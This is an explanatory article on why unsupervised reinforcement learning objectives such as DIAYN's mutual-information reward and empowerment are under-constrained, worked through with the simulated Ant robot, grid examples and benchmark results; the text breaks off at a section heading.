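# Under-constrained objectives in unsupervised reinforcement learning: why learning useful behaviour without environment rewards is hard

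## What it means to learn behaviour without a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward it receives over time. In unsupervised reinforcement learning, the environment provides no reward. The agent still trains, usually to prepare for tasks that are specified later, so the researcher has to choose another quantity for it to maximise. This choice is difficult because the agent can maximise many of the candidate quantities through behaviour that nobody wants, such as a robot holding a series of slightly different poses.

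### The Ant: states, actions, rewards and returns

Much of the research uses a simulated four-legged robot called the Ant. In the Farama Foundation's *Ant*, a standard version of this simulation, the robot is 75 cm tall and weighs about 0.9 kg. Each leg has two parts, which gives the robot eight hinges.

An *action* is a list of eight numbers between −1 and 1, one torque per hinge, and the agent picks a new action every 0.05 seconds. The *state* is what the agent observes before each pick. By default it has 105 numbers: 13 for the torso's height and orientation and the joint angles, 14 for velocities, and 78 for the external forces on the body parts. It excludes the robot's x and y position on the floor unless the user turns that on. A *policy*, π(a | s), is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action a in each state s. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds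 of simulated time, but ends early if the torso sinks below 0.2 m or rises above 1 m.

The Ant also comes with a reward for running forward. At each step the agent receives

reward = 1 + forward speed − 0.5 × (sum of the squared torques) − contact cost

where the 1 is a bonus for staying within the permitted height and the contact cost, a penalty for hard impacts, never exceeds about 0.04. Suppose the Ant walks forward at 1 metre per second with every torque at 0.5. The squared torques sum to 8 × 0.25 = 2, so the reward, leaving contact aside, is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. An Ant that rests motionless with its motors off, at a permitted height, earns 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 as well.

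Agents maximise the *return*, G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, which is the sum of rewards over time. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step gives a return of about 100.

Returns rank behaviours, but not necessarily in the order a person would choose. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that receives a return of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes once has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked, although many passengers would rather stay parked. The Ant's slow walker and motionless robot rank equally, although the designers plainly wanted the robot to run.

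### Why researchers want to do without rewards

Somebody has to write a reward function for every task. Sharma (2020) explains in the blog post *DADS* that the engineering effort becomes untenable when the number of tasks is large. A robot that learns to open doors may need sensors that detect each door's orientation, and other tasks need people to label the "goal" states by hand. With physical robots, a person or a purpose-built mechanism also has to put the robot back where it started after each episode, as Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020) describe in *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*.

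Language models can now write reward functions as program code, which weakens the argument that rewards take too much effort to design but does not remove it. Eureka, a system built on GPT-4, matched human experts at reward design in 83% of 29 environments, according to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), but it needs many full training runs for each task. The generated rewards also miss things that a person would notice at once. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) tested several such systems on a request for an Ant robot that moves sideways like a crab. Policies trained on Eureka's reward scored 1.8% on a measure of correct foot contact. Those trained on the reward from another system, Text2Reward, scored 65.2%, the best result on that measure, yet a video-language model rated their match with the request at only 2.72 out of 5. *ROOT*'s own method, which uses videos of the trained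 robot to revise rewards, scored 47.7% and 4.44. The paper also cites figures showing that 92% of practitioners tune rewards by hand and 89% report suboptimal ones.

Checking a reward also takes work. Muslimani and colleagues note that the common way is to train a policy on the reward and look at the result, which takes a lot of computation and can end with a reward that suits only one algorithm or simulator.

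Practising without a reward could also reduce the need for human feedback. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, point out that in many settings interacting with the environment takes almost no resources, while judging the behaviour requires human feedback. An agent could therefore practise at length and have people judge its behaviour only at the end. One period of practice could also serve many tasks.

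### Practice first, task later

This reasoning leads to a two-phase set-up. In the first phase, the agent interacts with its environment without an *extrinsic reward*, which is a task score supplied by the environment or its designer. In the second, the researcher reveals a *downstream task* with an extrinsic reward and measures how much the first phase helped.

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) turned the set-up into a benchmark. Agents practised for up to 2 million steps without a reward, then trained for 100,000 steps with a task reward. A four-legged robot, for instance, practised without knowing whether it would later have to stand, walk, jump or run. The benchmark has twelve such tasks across three simulated bodies. The researchers tested eight methods with the same underlying learning algorithm, so only the practice objective differed. *URLB* counted a task as solved when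 the agent matched an ordinary agent that had trained on the task reward for 2 million steps.

On most tasks, no method came close to that level, and the best reached 40–70% of it. Agents that observed joint positions and velocities directly, rather than camera images, often did about as well from scratch as they did after practice. Lengthening the reward-free phase did not reliably help either, and in 9 of 18 comparisons the later score stayed flat or fell. These results are from 2021, and several later methods do better. But a shortage of practice time cannot explain the low scores, since agents were spending the extra steps on something that did not transfer.

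Some researchers divide the phases differently. In *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019) allow no training in the second phase, so the agent has to perform the new task immediately by planning with what it already knows. Wayfarer, the method in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), has no separate phases. The choices it makes while pursuing the task affect the experience from which it learns new behaviours, and those behaviours change what it can choose next. Because a task reward always influences what such a method learns, it avoids the difficulty of practising for an unknown purpose.

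### Skills and the information they carry

In place of the missing extrinsic reward, the agent computes an *intrinsic reward* from its own experience, for example a score for how surprising a state was. The learning machinery stays as it was. The agent maximises the expected value of

r_int(s₀, z, s₁) + γ r_int(s₁, z, s₂) + γ² r_int(s₂, z, s₃) + …

where each term depends only on the states the agent passed through and on a code z.

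One behaviour is rarely enough to prepare for many tasks, so the policy π(a | s, z) takes a code z as an input. A *skill* is this policy with z held fixed while it runs. For example, a single network might make the Ant walk left when z = 1 and right when z = 2. Researchers typically draw z at random at the start of an episode and want different codes to produce different behaviour.

To turn "different behaviour" into a number, many methods borrow two quantities from information theory. *Entropy* measures uncertainty. For a quantity Z that takes each value z with probability p(z),

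H(Z) = −Σ p(z) ln p(z).

If the agent chooses between two skills by a fair coin toss, then H(Z) = −(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, or one bit. The nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms.

*Mutual information* measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once an observer sees something else, here the state S that the skill has reached:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S).

The last term, H(Z | S), is the uncertainty about the skill that remains after the observer has seen the state. Suppose one skill always takes the Ant to the left side of a room and the other always takes it to the right. Once their paths have separated, the observer can tell from the state which skill is running, so H(Z | S) = 0 and the mutual information is the full 0.69 nats. If both skills lead to the same states, the observer learns nothing about the skill from the state, and the mutual information is 0.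 If seeing the state leaves the observer 90% sure of the skill, the remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33 nats and the mutual information is about 0.37 nats.

With two equally likely skills, 0.69 nats is also the maximum score, since an observer cannot remove more uncertainty than there was. If the Ant instead stands still under both codes, with one knee at 0.50 radians under the first and 0.51 under the second, an observer with exact sensors can still tell the skills apart every time, so the score is again 0.69. Eysenbach and colleagues recognised that a slight difference in states is enough to make two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse.

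### What "under-constrained" means

Classical optimisation has long dealt with problems of this shape. Take two numbers x and y and maximise

f(x, y) = −(x + y − 1)².

The maximum value of f is 0, which it reaches whenever x + y = 1. The solutions include (½, ½), (1, 0) and (100, −99), and together they form an infinite line. *Least-norm solutions of underdetermined equations*, a set of Stanford University lecture slides, explains that whenever there are more unknowns than equations, the unknowns are "underspecified" and the remaining freedom can be used to meet further specifications. Here, two unknowns and one equation leave one degree of freedom.

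A common further specification is that the numbers be small. Among all points on the line, find the one with the smallest x² + y². The standard tool is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight λ on the constraint:

L = x² + y² − λ(x + y − 1).

At the solution, small changes in x or y leave L unchanged, which gives 2x = λ and 2y = λ. So x = y, and because x + y = 1, the solution is (½, ½), with λ = 1. (The Stanford slides put a plus sign before the multiplier, which would make it −1.) The multiplier measures how fast the smallest x² + y² grows as the constraint changes. If the constraint were x + y = c, that minimum would be c²/2, which grows at rate c, so at c = 1 a small increase in c raises the minimum by about the same amount. In reinforcement learning nobody can solve such equations on paper, so the training procedure adjusts λ little by little until the constraint holds.

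A cruder approach is to add the preference for small numbers to the original requirement with a fixed weight μ, and minimise (x + y − 1)² + μ(x² + y²). The solution is then x = y = 1/(2 + μ). For μ = 0.1, each is about 0.48, which is close to the line x + y = 1. For μ = 2, each is 0.25, so the preference for small numbers has pulled the sum down to ½, well short of the required 1. Anyone who adds a bonus term to an intrinsic reward faces the same trade-off in choosing its weight.

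The second criterion alone determines which of the tied points is chosen, and it has to come from outside f. If we had preferred the smallest x² + 4y² instead, the answer would have been (0.8, 0.2). Both answers give the same value of f, so f provides no basis for choosing between them. Similarly, an *under-constrained objective* in reinforcement learning is one that many behaviours, both useful and useless, satisfy equally well.

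### Ties and useless best solutions

An objective can also fail by specifying the wrong goal, which looks much the same to someone watching the robot. Suppose a person wants x + y = 3 but writes down f as above. All the points on the line are now wrong, and (1.5, 1.5), which is right, scores −4. Adding a preference for small numbers only picks out one of the wrong points, so the person has to change f.

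The two faults therefore need different repairs. When good and bad behaviour both get the highest score, the objective can stay, but it needs a further criterion or a constraint to separate them. When the highest-scoring behaviour is itself useless, a criterion that only breaks ties won't change what the agent learns, and more training will only make it better at that useless behaviour.

Scoring the wanted behaviour under the same objective can show which fault is present. The two Ant skills that differ by a hundredth of a radian score 0.69 nats, and walking left and walking right would score the same, so this is a tie. Sadikoglu and colleagues describe a case that is harder to classify, a four-legged robot that is meant to trot but pulls itself along on its front legs, dragging the hind ones, and still gets a high reward for forward motion. A video of the robot cannot show what went wrong,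 because that depends on how much reward a proper trot would get. If a trot would get exactly the same reward, there is a tie. If it would get less because dragging is faster, the best solution under the reward is useless. If it would get more, the reward ranks the two correctly and the training procedure failed to find the better one.

### Sharma's question

In a May 2020 post, Sharma described unsupervised reinforcement learning as "severely under-constrained". Sharma wrote that useful behaviour can be hard to learn without rewards from the environment, and asked whether there are "meaningful properties of the agent-environment interaction" that could lead to better skills. Sharma proposed predictability, meaning that a skill should change the environment in a way the agent can foresee.

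In a paper from the month before, Sharma and colleagues concede that learning without rewards leaves "limited control over the kinds of skills that emerge". They recommend two remedies, learning skills so varied that some are likely to be useful and letting the user choose the dimensions along which the agent explores. For example, when they judged the Ant's skills only by its x and y position on the floor, the skills became better suited to moving around. Choosing those dimensions is not a reward, but it steers the agent towards movement, so the resulting gaits are partly the work of the person who made the choice.

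Researchers have proposed other properties, before and since. A skill might be worth having because an observer can tell it apart from the rest, because it keeps many options open, or because it leads somewhere new. It might also be worth having because it carries the robot far, moves objects, or reaches states that take a long time to reach. Some researchers add explicit limits on what skills may do, or use guidance from people and recorded data. For language models, some methods use the model's own confidence as the reward. Each of these is an answer to Sharma's question, and each needs a standard for what counts as "useful". Most of the experiments use the standard built into the two-phase set-up, that a behaviour is useful if it helps with tasks named later. This standard is provisional because it doesn't specify which tasks those are or how wide a range of them one period of practice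 could help with.

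## Skills that can be told apart (DIAYN)

If an agent has several skills, an observer should at least be able to tell them apart. *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach et al.) introduced DIAYN, a training method based on this requirement. DIAYN trains the skills alongside a second network, the *discriminator*, which estimates from the current state which skill is running. A skill earns more reward when the discriminator assigns it a higher probability.

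### The objective

DIAYN sets three requirements for its skills. Each skill should determine which states the agent visits. An observer should be able to recognise the skill from those states rather than from the agent's actions, because some actions have no visible effect. For example, someone watching a robot arm hold a cup cannot see how hard it grips. Finally, the agent should act as randomly as it can while keeping the skill recognisable. Eysenbach and colleagues expected this last requirement to keep skills away from each other's states, since an agent acting randomly near another skill's states will stray into them.

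With S for the state, A for the action and Z for the skill, the three requirements become

F = I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S).

I(S; Z) is the mutual information between states and skills. H(A | S) is the uncertainty about the action given the state, with all the skills pooled. I(A; Z | S) measures how much the action reveals about the skill beyond what the state does, and the objective penalises this by subtracting it.

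As before, I(S; Z) equals H(Z) − H(Z | S). The last term splits in the same way:

I(A; Z | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, Z)

After substitution, H(A | S) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels:

F = H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z).

H(Z) is largest when the agent uses all its skills equally often. H(Z | S) is smallest when the skill can be identified from the state. H(A | S, Z) is large when each skill acts randomly.

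### From the objective to a reward

To compute H(Z | S), the agent would need p(z | s), the true probability that skill z is running given state s. It cannot work this out for every state, so DIAYN uses the discriminator's estimate q(z | s) instead. An estimate that differs from the true probability always has a lower average logarithm, so the substitution can only understate the objective:

F ≥ H(A | S, Z) + E[ln q(z | s) − ln p(z)].

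In the earlier example, the state identified which of two skills was running with 90% certainty, and the mutual information was 0.37 nats. If a poorly trained discriminator gives the more likely skill a probability of only 60%, the average of ln q is 0.9 ln 0.6 + 0.1 ln 0.4 ≈ −0.55, and the estimated mutual information is 0.69 − 0.55 = 0.14 nats. As the discriminator's probability approaches 90%, the estimated mutual information rises towards 0.37.

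The expression inside the expectation becomes the reward at each step:

r = ln q(z | s) − ln p(z).

With two skills, the agent receives a reward of ln 0.9 + ln 2 ≈ 0.59 when the discriminator assigns the correct skill a probability of 90%, 0 at 50%, and −1.61 at 10%.

If all skills are equally likely, −ln p(z) is the same number at every step (ln 50 ≈ 3.91 with 50 skills). Eysenbach and colleagues keep this constant because ln q is never above zero, so without it the agent would do best to end the episode as soon as possible. Adding the constant makes the reward positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance, so the agent gains by staying alive. They add that designers can remove the constant in environments such as mountain car, where a car has to get up a hill and should finish quickly. The designer therefore has to know whether long episodes are desirable.

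Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a skill z at random and keep it for the whole episode.
2. Let the policy act, and compute the reward from the discriminator's estimate at each state.
3. Update the policy with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises the reward plus α times the randomness of the actions. DIAYN uses α = 0.1.
4. Train the discriminator on the visited states, each labelled with the skill that produced it.

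The policy and the discriminator cooperate, since both do better when the skills are easy to recognise. But the reward keeps changing as the discriminator learns, as the survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) points out.

The weight α also has to be chosen carefully. When Eysenbach and colleagues tested DIAYN on a point moving around a box, a small α produced skills that travelled far in different directions but left large areas unvisited. A larger α spread the skills over more of the box, but raising it further made them hard to tell apart.

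### Why every skill gets equal practice

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC; Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) used mutual information to learn skills before DIAYN did. It maximised the information that an episode's final state gives about the skill when the starting state is known. DIAYN instead rewards the agent at every state in the episode. VIC could also learn the *prior* p(z), which sets how often the agent practises each skill.

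One reason to learn the prior is that it can correct for duplicate skills. Gregor and colleagues give an example with three skills, where the first always leads to one state and the other two both lead to a second state. An agent that uses all three equally often reaches the two states with probabilities ⅓ and ⅔, so the mutual information between skills and states is 0.64 nats. If it uses the first skill half the time, the mutual information rises to 0.69 nats.

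The prior also gives less probability to skills that are merely undertrained. Eysenbach and colleagues derive that the best prior makes p(z) proportional to e raised to the average of ln q(z | s). If the discriminator gives one of ten skills a probability of 0.9 whenever that skill runs, and gives each of the others only 0.1 when it runs, the recognisable skill gets half of all episodes and the other nine share the rest. The effective number of skills, e to the power H(Z), falls from ten to six. The favoured skill now gets more practice, so it is likely to become still more recognisable, while the others have less chance to improve.

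Eysenbach and colleagues tested this with 50 skills and found that learning the prior cut the effective number of skills about tenfold. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the agent soon sampled only a few. DIAYN therefore keeps the prior uniform, which also maximizes H(Z).

The researchers made their version of VIC by adding a learned prior to DIAYN, so the comparison is narrower than one between DIAYN and the original VIC. Gregor and colleagues had already mentioned the option of a fixed prior and used one in a grid-world experiment, where 30 skills learned to end in different places. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) makes the same observation about their experiments. Later work in the VIC line, such as *IR-VIC* (2019), also keeps the prior fixed and cites DIAYN for the choice. The tenfold drop is therefore evidence against learning the prior, but it provides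 little evidence about VIC's use of final states.

### What the simulated robots learned

Without any task reward, the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The ant learned to jump and to walk in many kinds of curves, but none of its skills made it walk in a straight line.

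Eysenbach and colleagues then scored the skills with the standard task rewards, which the agents had never received. Some hopper skills scored at least 1,000. Ordinary algorithms trained directly on that reward reach 1,000 to 3,000, but a hopper can get about 1,000 by standing for the whole episode. No Ant skill scored above 1,000, and the curved walks scored less than a motionless Ant, which earns roughly 1,000 in an episode.

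The skills were more useful as a starting point. On all three robots, an agent that began from its best DIAYN skill learned the task faster than one that began from scratch, although the comparison doesn't count the steps spent learning the skills. A controller trained to choose among the half-cheetah's skills every ten steps also quickly learned to jump hurdles.

### Small differences score as well as large ones

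Mutual information contains no measure of distance. Suppose f is an *invertible* transformation of the states, meaning that anyone who knows f(s) can recover s. An observer who sees f(s) then knows exactly as much about the skill as one who sees s, so

I(f(S); Z) = I(S; Z).

Suppose one skill moves the Ant 5 metres to the left and another moves it 5 metres to the right. Multiplying every position by 0.001 reduces these distances to 5 millimetres, but the mutual information is still 0.69 nats.

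In this example, the random scatter in each skill's final position shrinks along with the distances, but on a real or simulated robot it may not. If each skill misses its target by about a centimetre, skills with targets 5 millimetres from the start will have overlapping final positions, and the score will fall. Skills therefore have to differ by more than their own scatter. But a robot that holds a pose has very little scatter, so a tiny difference between poses is enough.

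The same problem arises when z is a continuous number rather than one of a fixed set. In *Lipschitz-Constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) write the reward for this case, up to a constant, as −½‖z − μ(s)‖², where μ(s) is the discriminator's estimate of z. Suppose skill z bends the Ant's knee to 0.5 + 0.01z radians. The discriminator can recover z exactly by subtracting 0.5 from the angle and multiplying by 100. If skill z instead walks 5z metres, the discriminator can divide the distance by 5. Both sets of skills get the maximum reward, as do infinitely many others. Park and colleagues argue that training will usually settle on whichever set is easiest to learn, which is likely to be a set of poses.

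*CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent on a 10 × 10 grid with four equally likely skills. If each skill moves the agent to a different neighbouring cell, the cell identifies the skill, so H(Z | S) = 0 and the mutual information is H(Z) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. This is the maximum for four skills, even though the agent has reached only four of the hundred cells.

Writing the mutual information as H(S) − H(S | Z) doesn't change the objective, even though the H(S) term rewards visits to many cells. The table compares three ways of using the four skills, ignoring the cell where they all start.

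| What the four skills do | Cells visited | H(S) | H(S \| Z) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each steps to a neighbouring cell | 4 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Each goes to a different corner | 4 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Each roams evenly over its own quarter | 100 | 4.61 | 3.22 | 1.39 |

Roaming adds 3.22 nats to H(S), but it adds the same amount to H(S | Z). Laskin and colleagues accept that an agent trained with this version may explore widely at first, but they point out that it can still settle on the neighbouring cells once the discriminator is accurate.

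More skills would force the agent to use more of the grid. With a hundred skills, it could reach the maximum of ln 100 ≈ 4.61 only by giving each skill its own cell. Adding skills helps less on a robot, whose joints move continuously, because a hundred knee angles spaced 0.01 radians apart fit into a single radian.

### The entropy term and the "unique optimum"

The four-skill example seems to contradict the DIAYN paper's claim that on grid worlds the "unique optimum" is to divide the states evenly between the skills, with each skill visiting all of its share equally often. The proofs in the paper's appendix establish less. One leaves out the entropy term H(A | S, Z) and shows that an even split is *an* optimum, which the table also shows. The other includes the term and shows that an even split comes close to the optimum. Both assume that the visited states match each skill's long-run distribution,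 as they would in an infinitely long episode.

The entropy term does favour the even split. On the 10 × 10 grid, the actions are up, down, left and right, and an agent that walks into a wall stays put. If each of two skills moves around its own half, it can choose actions at random except along the border with the other skill. By the paper's formula, its action entropy is ln 4 × (1 − 1/20) ≈ 1.32 nats, so the full objective is 0.69 + 1.32 = 2.01. If each skill instead stays in a single cell at the edge by pushing against the wall, it has to repeat the same action, so its entropy is 0 and the objective is only 0.69.

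So the claim about mutual information is compatible with the claim about the full objective. But with α = 0.1, the weight used in the robot experiments, the two totals are 0.82 and 0.69 nats, so the advantage of roaming shrinks from 1.32 nats to 0.13.

The term also rewards random actions rather than varied states. On a grid, random actions usually move the agent and so lead to varied states, but in other environments they can leave it where it is. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes an environment with five states: a start, two "reading" states that show which of two possible worlds the agent is in, and two "label" states that it cannot leave. Two skills each go to a different label state and then act at random, which changes nothing. The state identifies the skill, which adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats to the score, and the random choice among three actions adds ln 3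 ≈ 1.10. Both terms are at their maximum even though the agent never visits a reading state. The paper proves that simply reading is better exploration than any pair of skills with the top score. A robot might similarly earn the reward for random actions while holding a pose, if it can vary its motor torques a little without moving far.

### Frozen poses

When Park and colleagues trained DIAYN on the Ant without specifying which parts of the state mattered, the agent learned to hold different postures in place. They also put all the state variables on a common scale and measured the distance between the first and final states of an episode. On both the Ant and the half-cheetah, this distance was smaller for agents trained with DIAYN than for an agent acting at random.

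Longer training could make the skills less useful. In a hurdles task that used the learned half-cheetah skills, skills from 2 million practice episodes did worse than skills from 500,000. If the discriminator recognised every skill perfectly, moving and posing would earn the same reward, and the agent would have no reason to drift towards posing. But suppose it gives the correct skill a probability of 99% when the robot poses and 95% when it runs, because running is less regular. With two skills, posing earns 0.68 per step and running earns 0.64. The reward then favours the less useful behaviour, and an agent that optimises it better will pose more.

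Gregor and colleagues had found another effect that discourages exploration. When an agent reaches a new state, the discriminator has not yet learned which skill leads there and will probably predict the wrong one. The agent gets a low reward and learns to avoid that state, even if reaching it would have made a good skill later.

It is harder to explain why the Ant walked in the original experiments and froze in these, because the setups differed in more than one way. Park and colleagues used continuous codes and 200-step episodes, whereas the original experiments used a fixed set of skills and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) offers a general explanation, that DIAYN's undirected exploration produces the variety in behaviour and mutual information only sorts it into skills. If so, the outcome depends heavily on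 what the agent happens to do while exploring. Even when the Ant walks, the effects of a DIAYN skill can be hard to predict.

### What the test set-ups supplied

Some experiments with DIAYN also gave the agent information about which behaviour people wanted. The most direct form is the *x-y prior*, mentioned earlier, which judges skills only by the robot's position on the floor. A bent knee no longer makes a skill recognisable, so the robot has to move. Eysenbach and colleagues used the prior in one experiment, in which an Ant had to visit a series of waypoints. They reported that it improved the result and acknowledged that it was a form of supervision. Sharma and colleagues later used it in their benchmarks for both DIAYN and their own method, DADS.

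As Park and colleagues note, the x-y prior makes the agent neglect skills that don't involve moving around. It also doesn't solve the problem of scale, because two spots a few centimetres apart can be as easy to distinguish as two that are far apart.

Another aid is to leave the coordinates out of the policy's input while still giving them to the discriminator. This choice is easy to overlook because the standard Ant environment makes it by default. A policy that doesn't know its position can't use it to decide when to stop at a recognisable spot, so it is more likely to repeat the same gait. Even with both aids, DIAYN did not learn to travel far in the experiments by Park and colleagues.

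Other researchers have added a task reward to DIAYN and DADS. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) compares these versions with the originals. Without the environment's reward or later fine-tuning, DIAYN and DADS did not reliably learn high-scoring policies or adapt to changes in the environment's physics.

The rule for ending an episode can also act as a hidden reward. OpenAI Gym and DeepMind Control, two collections of test environments, both include a hopping robot. Episodes end when the robot loses its balance in Gym but always last 1,000 steps in DeepMind Control. Laskin and colleagues trained three agents on both versions: DIAYN, ICM (a curiosity method that seeks out states it predicts badly), and an agent that received a reward of 1 at every step. They scored the agents with the hopping reward, which none had received in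 training.

In Gym, the agent with a constant reward scored highest, and DIAYN beat ICM. In DeepMind Control, DIAYN and the constant-reward agent both scored close to zero, while ICM did somewhat better. A constant reward contains no information about hopping or skills. It worked in Gym because an agent stops collecting it after falling over, so the agent learned to stand and balance.

DIAYN's own reward can work in much the same way. With 50 perfectly recognisable skills, the reward is 3.91 at every step. A Gym hopper that falls after 100 steps receives a total of 391, while one that stays up for 1,000 steps receives about 3,910. In DeepMind Control, a hopper lying on the floor receives the same 3,910 if each skill lies there in a recognisable way.

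The hopping reward is a poor measure of diversity, since an agent that only stood still came first in Gym. ICM's lead in DeepMind Control was also small in absolute terms, because no agent there scored more than about 3. Resets can't explain all of DIAYN's early results either, since Gym's half-cheetah has no reset rule and still learned to run. Even so, the hopper's early success is weak evidence for the skill objective, because a constant reward did better.

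### When poses help

Laskin and colleagues also found frozen poses when they ran DIAYN on DeepMind Control's two-legged walker and four-legged robot. The table compares DIAYN's scores on URLB benchmark tasks with those of agents that skipped the practice phase. The last column gives URLB's standard for a solved task.

| Task | No practice | After DIAYN | 2 million task steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker: walk | 748 | 498 | 971 |
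| Walker: run | 325 | 158 | 796 |
| Four-legged robot: stand | 392 | 851 | 920 |
| Four-legged robot: run | 157 | 433 | 888 |
| Robot arm: reach top left | 116 | 19 | 191 |

Practice hurt the walker and the arm but more than doubled the four-legged robot's scores, even for running. Holding poses may have taught that robot to stay upright, which all of its tasks require. Frozen poses can therefore be useful, depending on the body and the later tasks.

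Researchers disagree about what to fix. In *Unsupervised skill discovery with contrastive intrinsic control* (2022), Laskin and colleagues argue that there is "nothing wrong" with maximising mutual information and blame poor approximations of it, especially discriminators that can handle only a few skills. The four-skill grid counts against this, since the mutual information there is exact and the agent still has no reason to leave the neighbouring cells. Their method also did best when its reward included varied movement but not recognisability. Park and colleagues blame the objective itself and replace it with one that rewards skills more for travelling further. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) keeps DIAYN's reward, while acknowledging that minimal differences can satisfy it, and uses recorded motions to determine which differences count.

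## Preparing for any task: empowerment and a proof of its limits

DIAYN rewards skills for being recognisable, whether or not they will help with a later task. Another approach is to ask how well the agent, not knowing which task it will get, would do on average or in the worst case over all the possible tasks.

### What practice can offer when the task is unknown

A task can be written as a reward function r that gives each state a number. Suppose r and −r are equally likely, so a task that rewards the agent for being in a room is as likely as one that penalizes it by the same amount. A fixed policy visits the same states under both. If its return is 5 under r, it is −5 under −r, and the average is zero. This holds for every such pair, so every fixed policy has an average return of zero, whether it makes the Ant run or leaves it lying on its back.

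In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) prove a general version of this. They measure intelligence by adding up an agent's returns over all well-behaved computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. If every environment has the same weight as the copy with its rewards reversed, an agent that ignores rewards scores zero. For example, an agent that always repeats one action may score well in some environments, but it scores equally badly in their reversed copies.

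The value of practice therefore has to come from what the agent does differently once it knows the task. Suppose it has one skill that leads to the left room and another that leads to the right, and each room independently gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. Either skill alone averages 0. An agent that sees the rewards before choosing the better room gets +1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, an average of 0.5. If both skills led to the left room, the average would be 0, because the choice between them would make no difference.

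This is a reason to have different skills, but how different they need to be depends on which tasks are likely. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) studies agents that must act on a new reward function immediately, and scores them by their expected return under an assumed distribution of tasks. In one such distribution, *white noise*, the rewards in different states are independent. A choice between two slightly different poses is then as useful as a choice between two different rooms. Another distribution makes the rewards of successive states similar.

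For example, suppose two skills end in states whose rewards each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the rewards are independent, the higher reward is 1/√π ≈ 0.56 on average. If their correlation is 0.99, as it might be for two nearly identical poses, the higher reward is only √(0.01/π) ≈ 0.06 on average.

Real tasks are not symmetric either. People want a robot on its feet more often than on its back, so a fixed habit of standing up has some value, as the four-legged robot's scores after DIAYN suggested. But that value depends on what people want, which the agent cannot learn from an environment without rewards.

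### Empowerment

An agent can also measure how much it is able to bring about, without considering tasks at all. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed this in 2005 under the name *empowerment*. They treated the environment as a communication channel, in which the agent's actions are the message sent and the later state is the message received. The capacity of a channel is the largest amount of information that a sender could get through it. For an agent in state s,

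𝔈(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where A is an action or a sequence of n actions, S′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over all probability distributions for A. Researchers usually measure empowerment in bits, which means using logarithms to base 2.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that an agent with perfect control over N distinguishable states has an empowerment of log₂ N bits. Suppose such an agent can move up, down, left or right on a grid, or stay put. In the centre, the five actions lead to five different cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same effect as staying put, which leaves three outcomes and an empowerment of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

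If the agent in the corner picked all five actions equally often, it would stay put three times in five, and the mutual information would be only 1.37 bits. The maximum is 1.58 bits, reached when the three outcomes are equally likely. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) points out that an empowerment-driven agent does not follow the capacity-achieving distribution when it acts. It uses that distribution only to score states, and then heads for states with high scores.

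Empowerment measures control, not variety. Suppose a wind blows the agent into one of five cells at random, whatever action the agent takes. Its next state is as varied as before, but its empowerment is 0 bits. Influence that the agent cannot observe doesn't count either, according to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021).

With longer action sequences, the agent takes more of its surroundings into account. In three steps it can reach 25 cells from the middle of a large grid (4.64 bits) but only 10 from a corner (3.32 bits). Computation grows quickly with length, from 125 sequences of three actions to almost ten million sequences of ten, so researchers use approximations such as skills. If the agent chooses among skill codes instead of action sequences, the mutual information that DIAYN maximises is a lower bound on how much control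 the skills could give it.

Empowerment can also leave ties. On a 10 × 10 grid, all 64 cells away from the walls have the same one-step empowerment of 2.32 bits, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them over the others. A longer horizon breaks some of these ties in favour of the middle, but an agent that settles there has only kept its options open and still needs a task before it can use them.

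### Evidence from people and simulated agents

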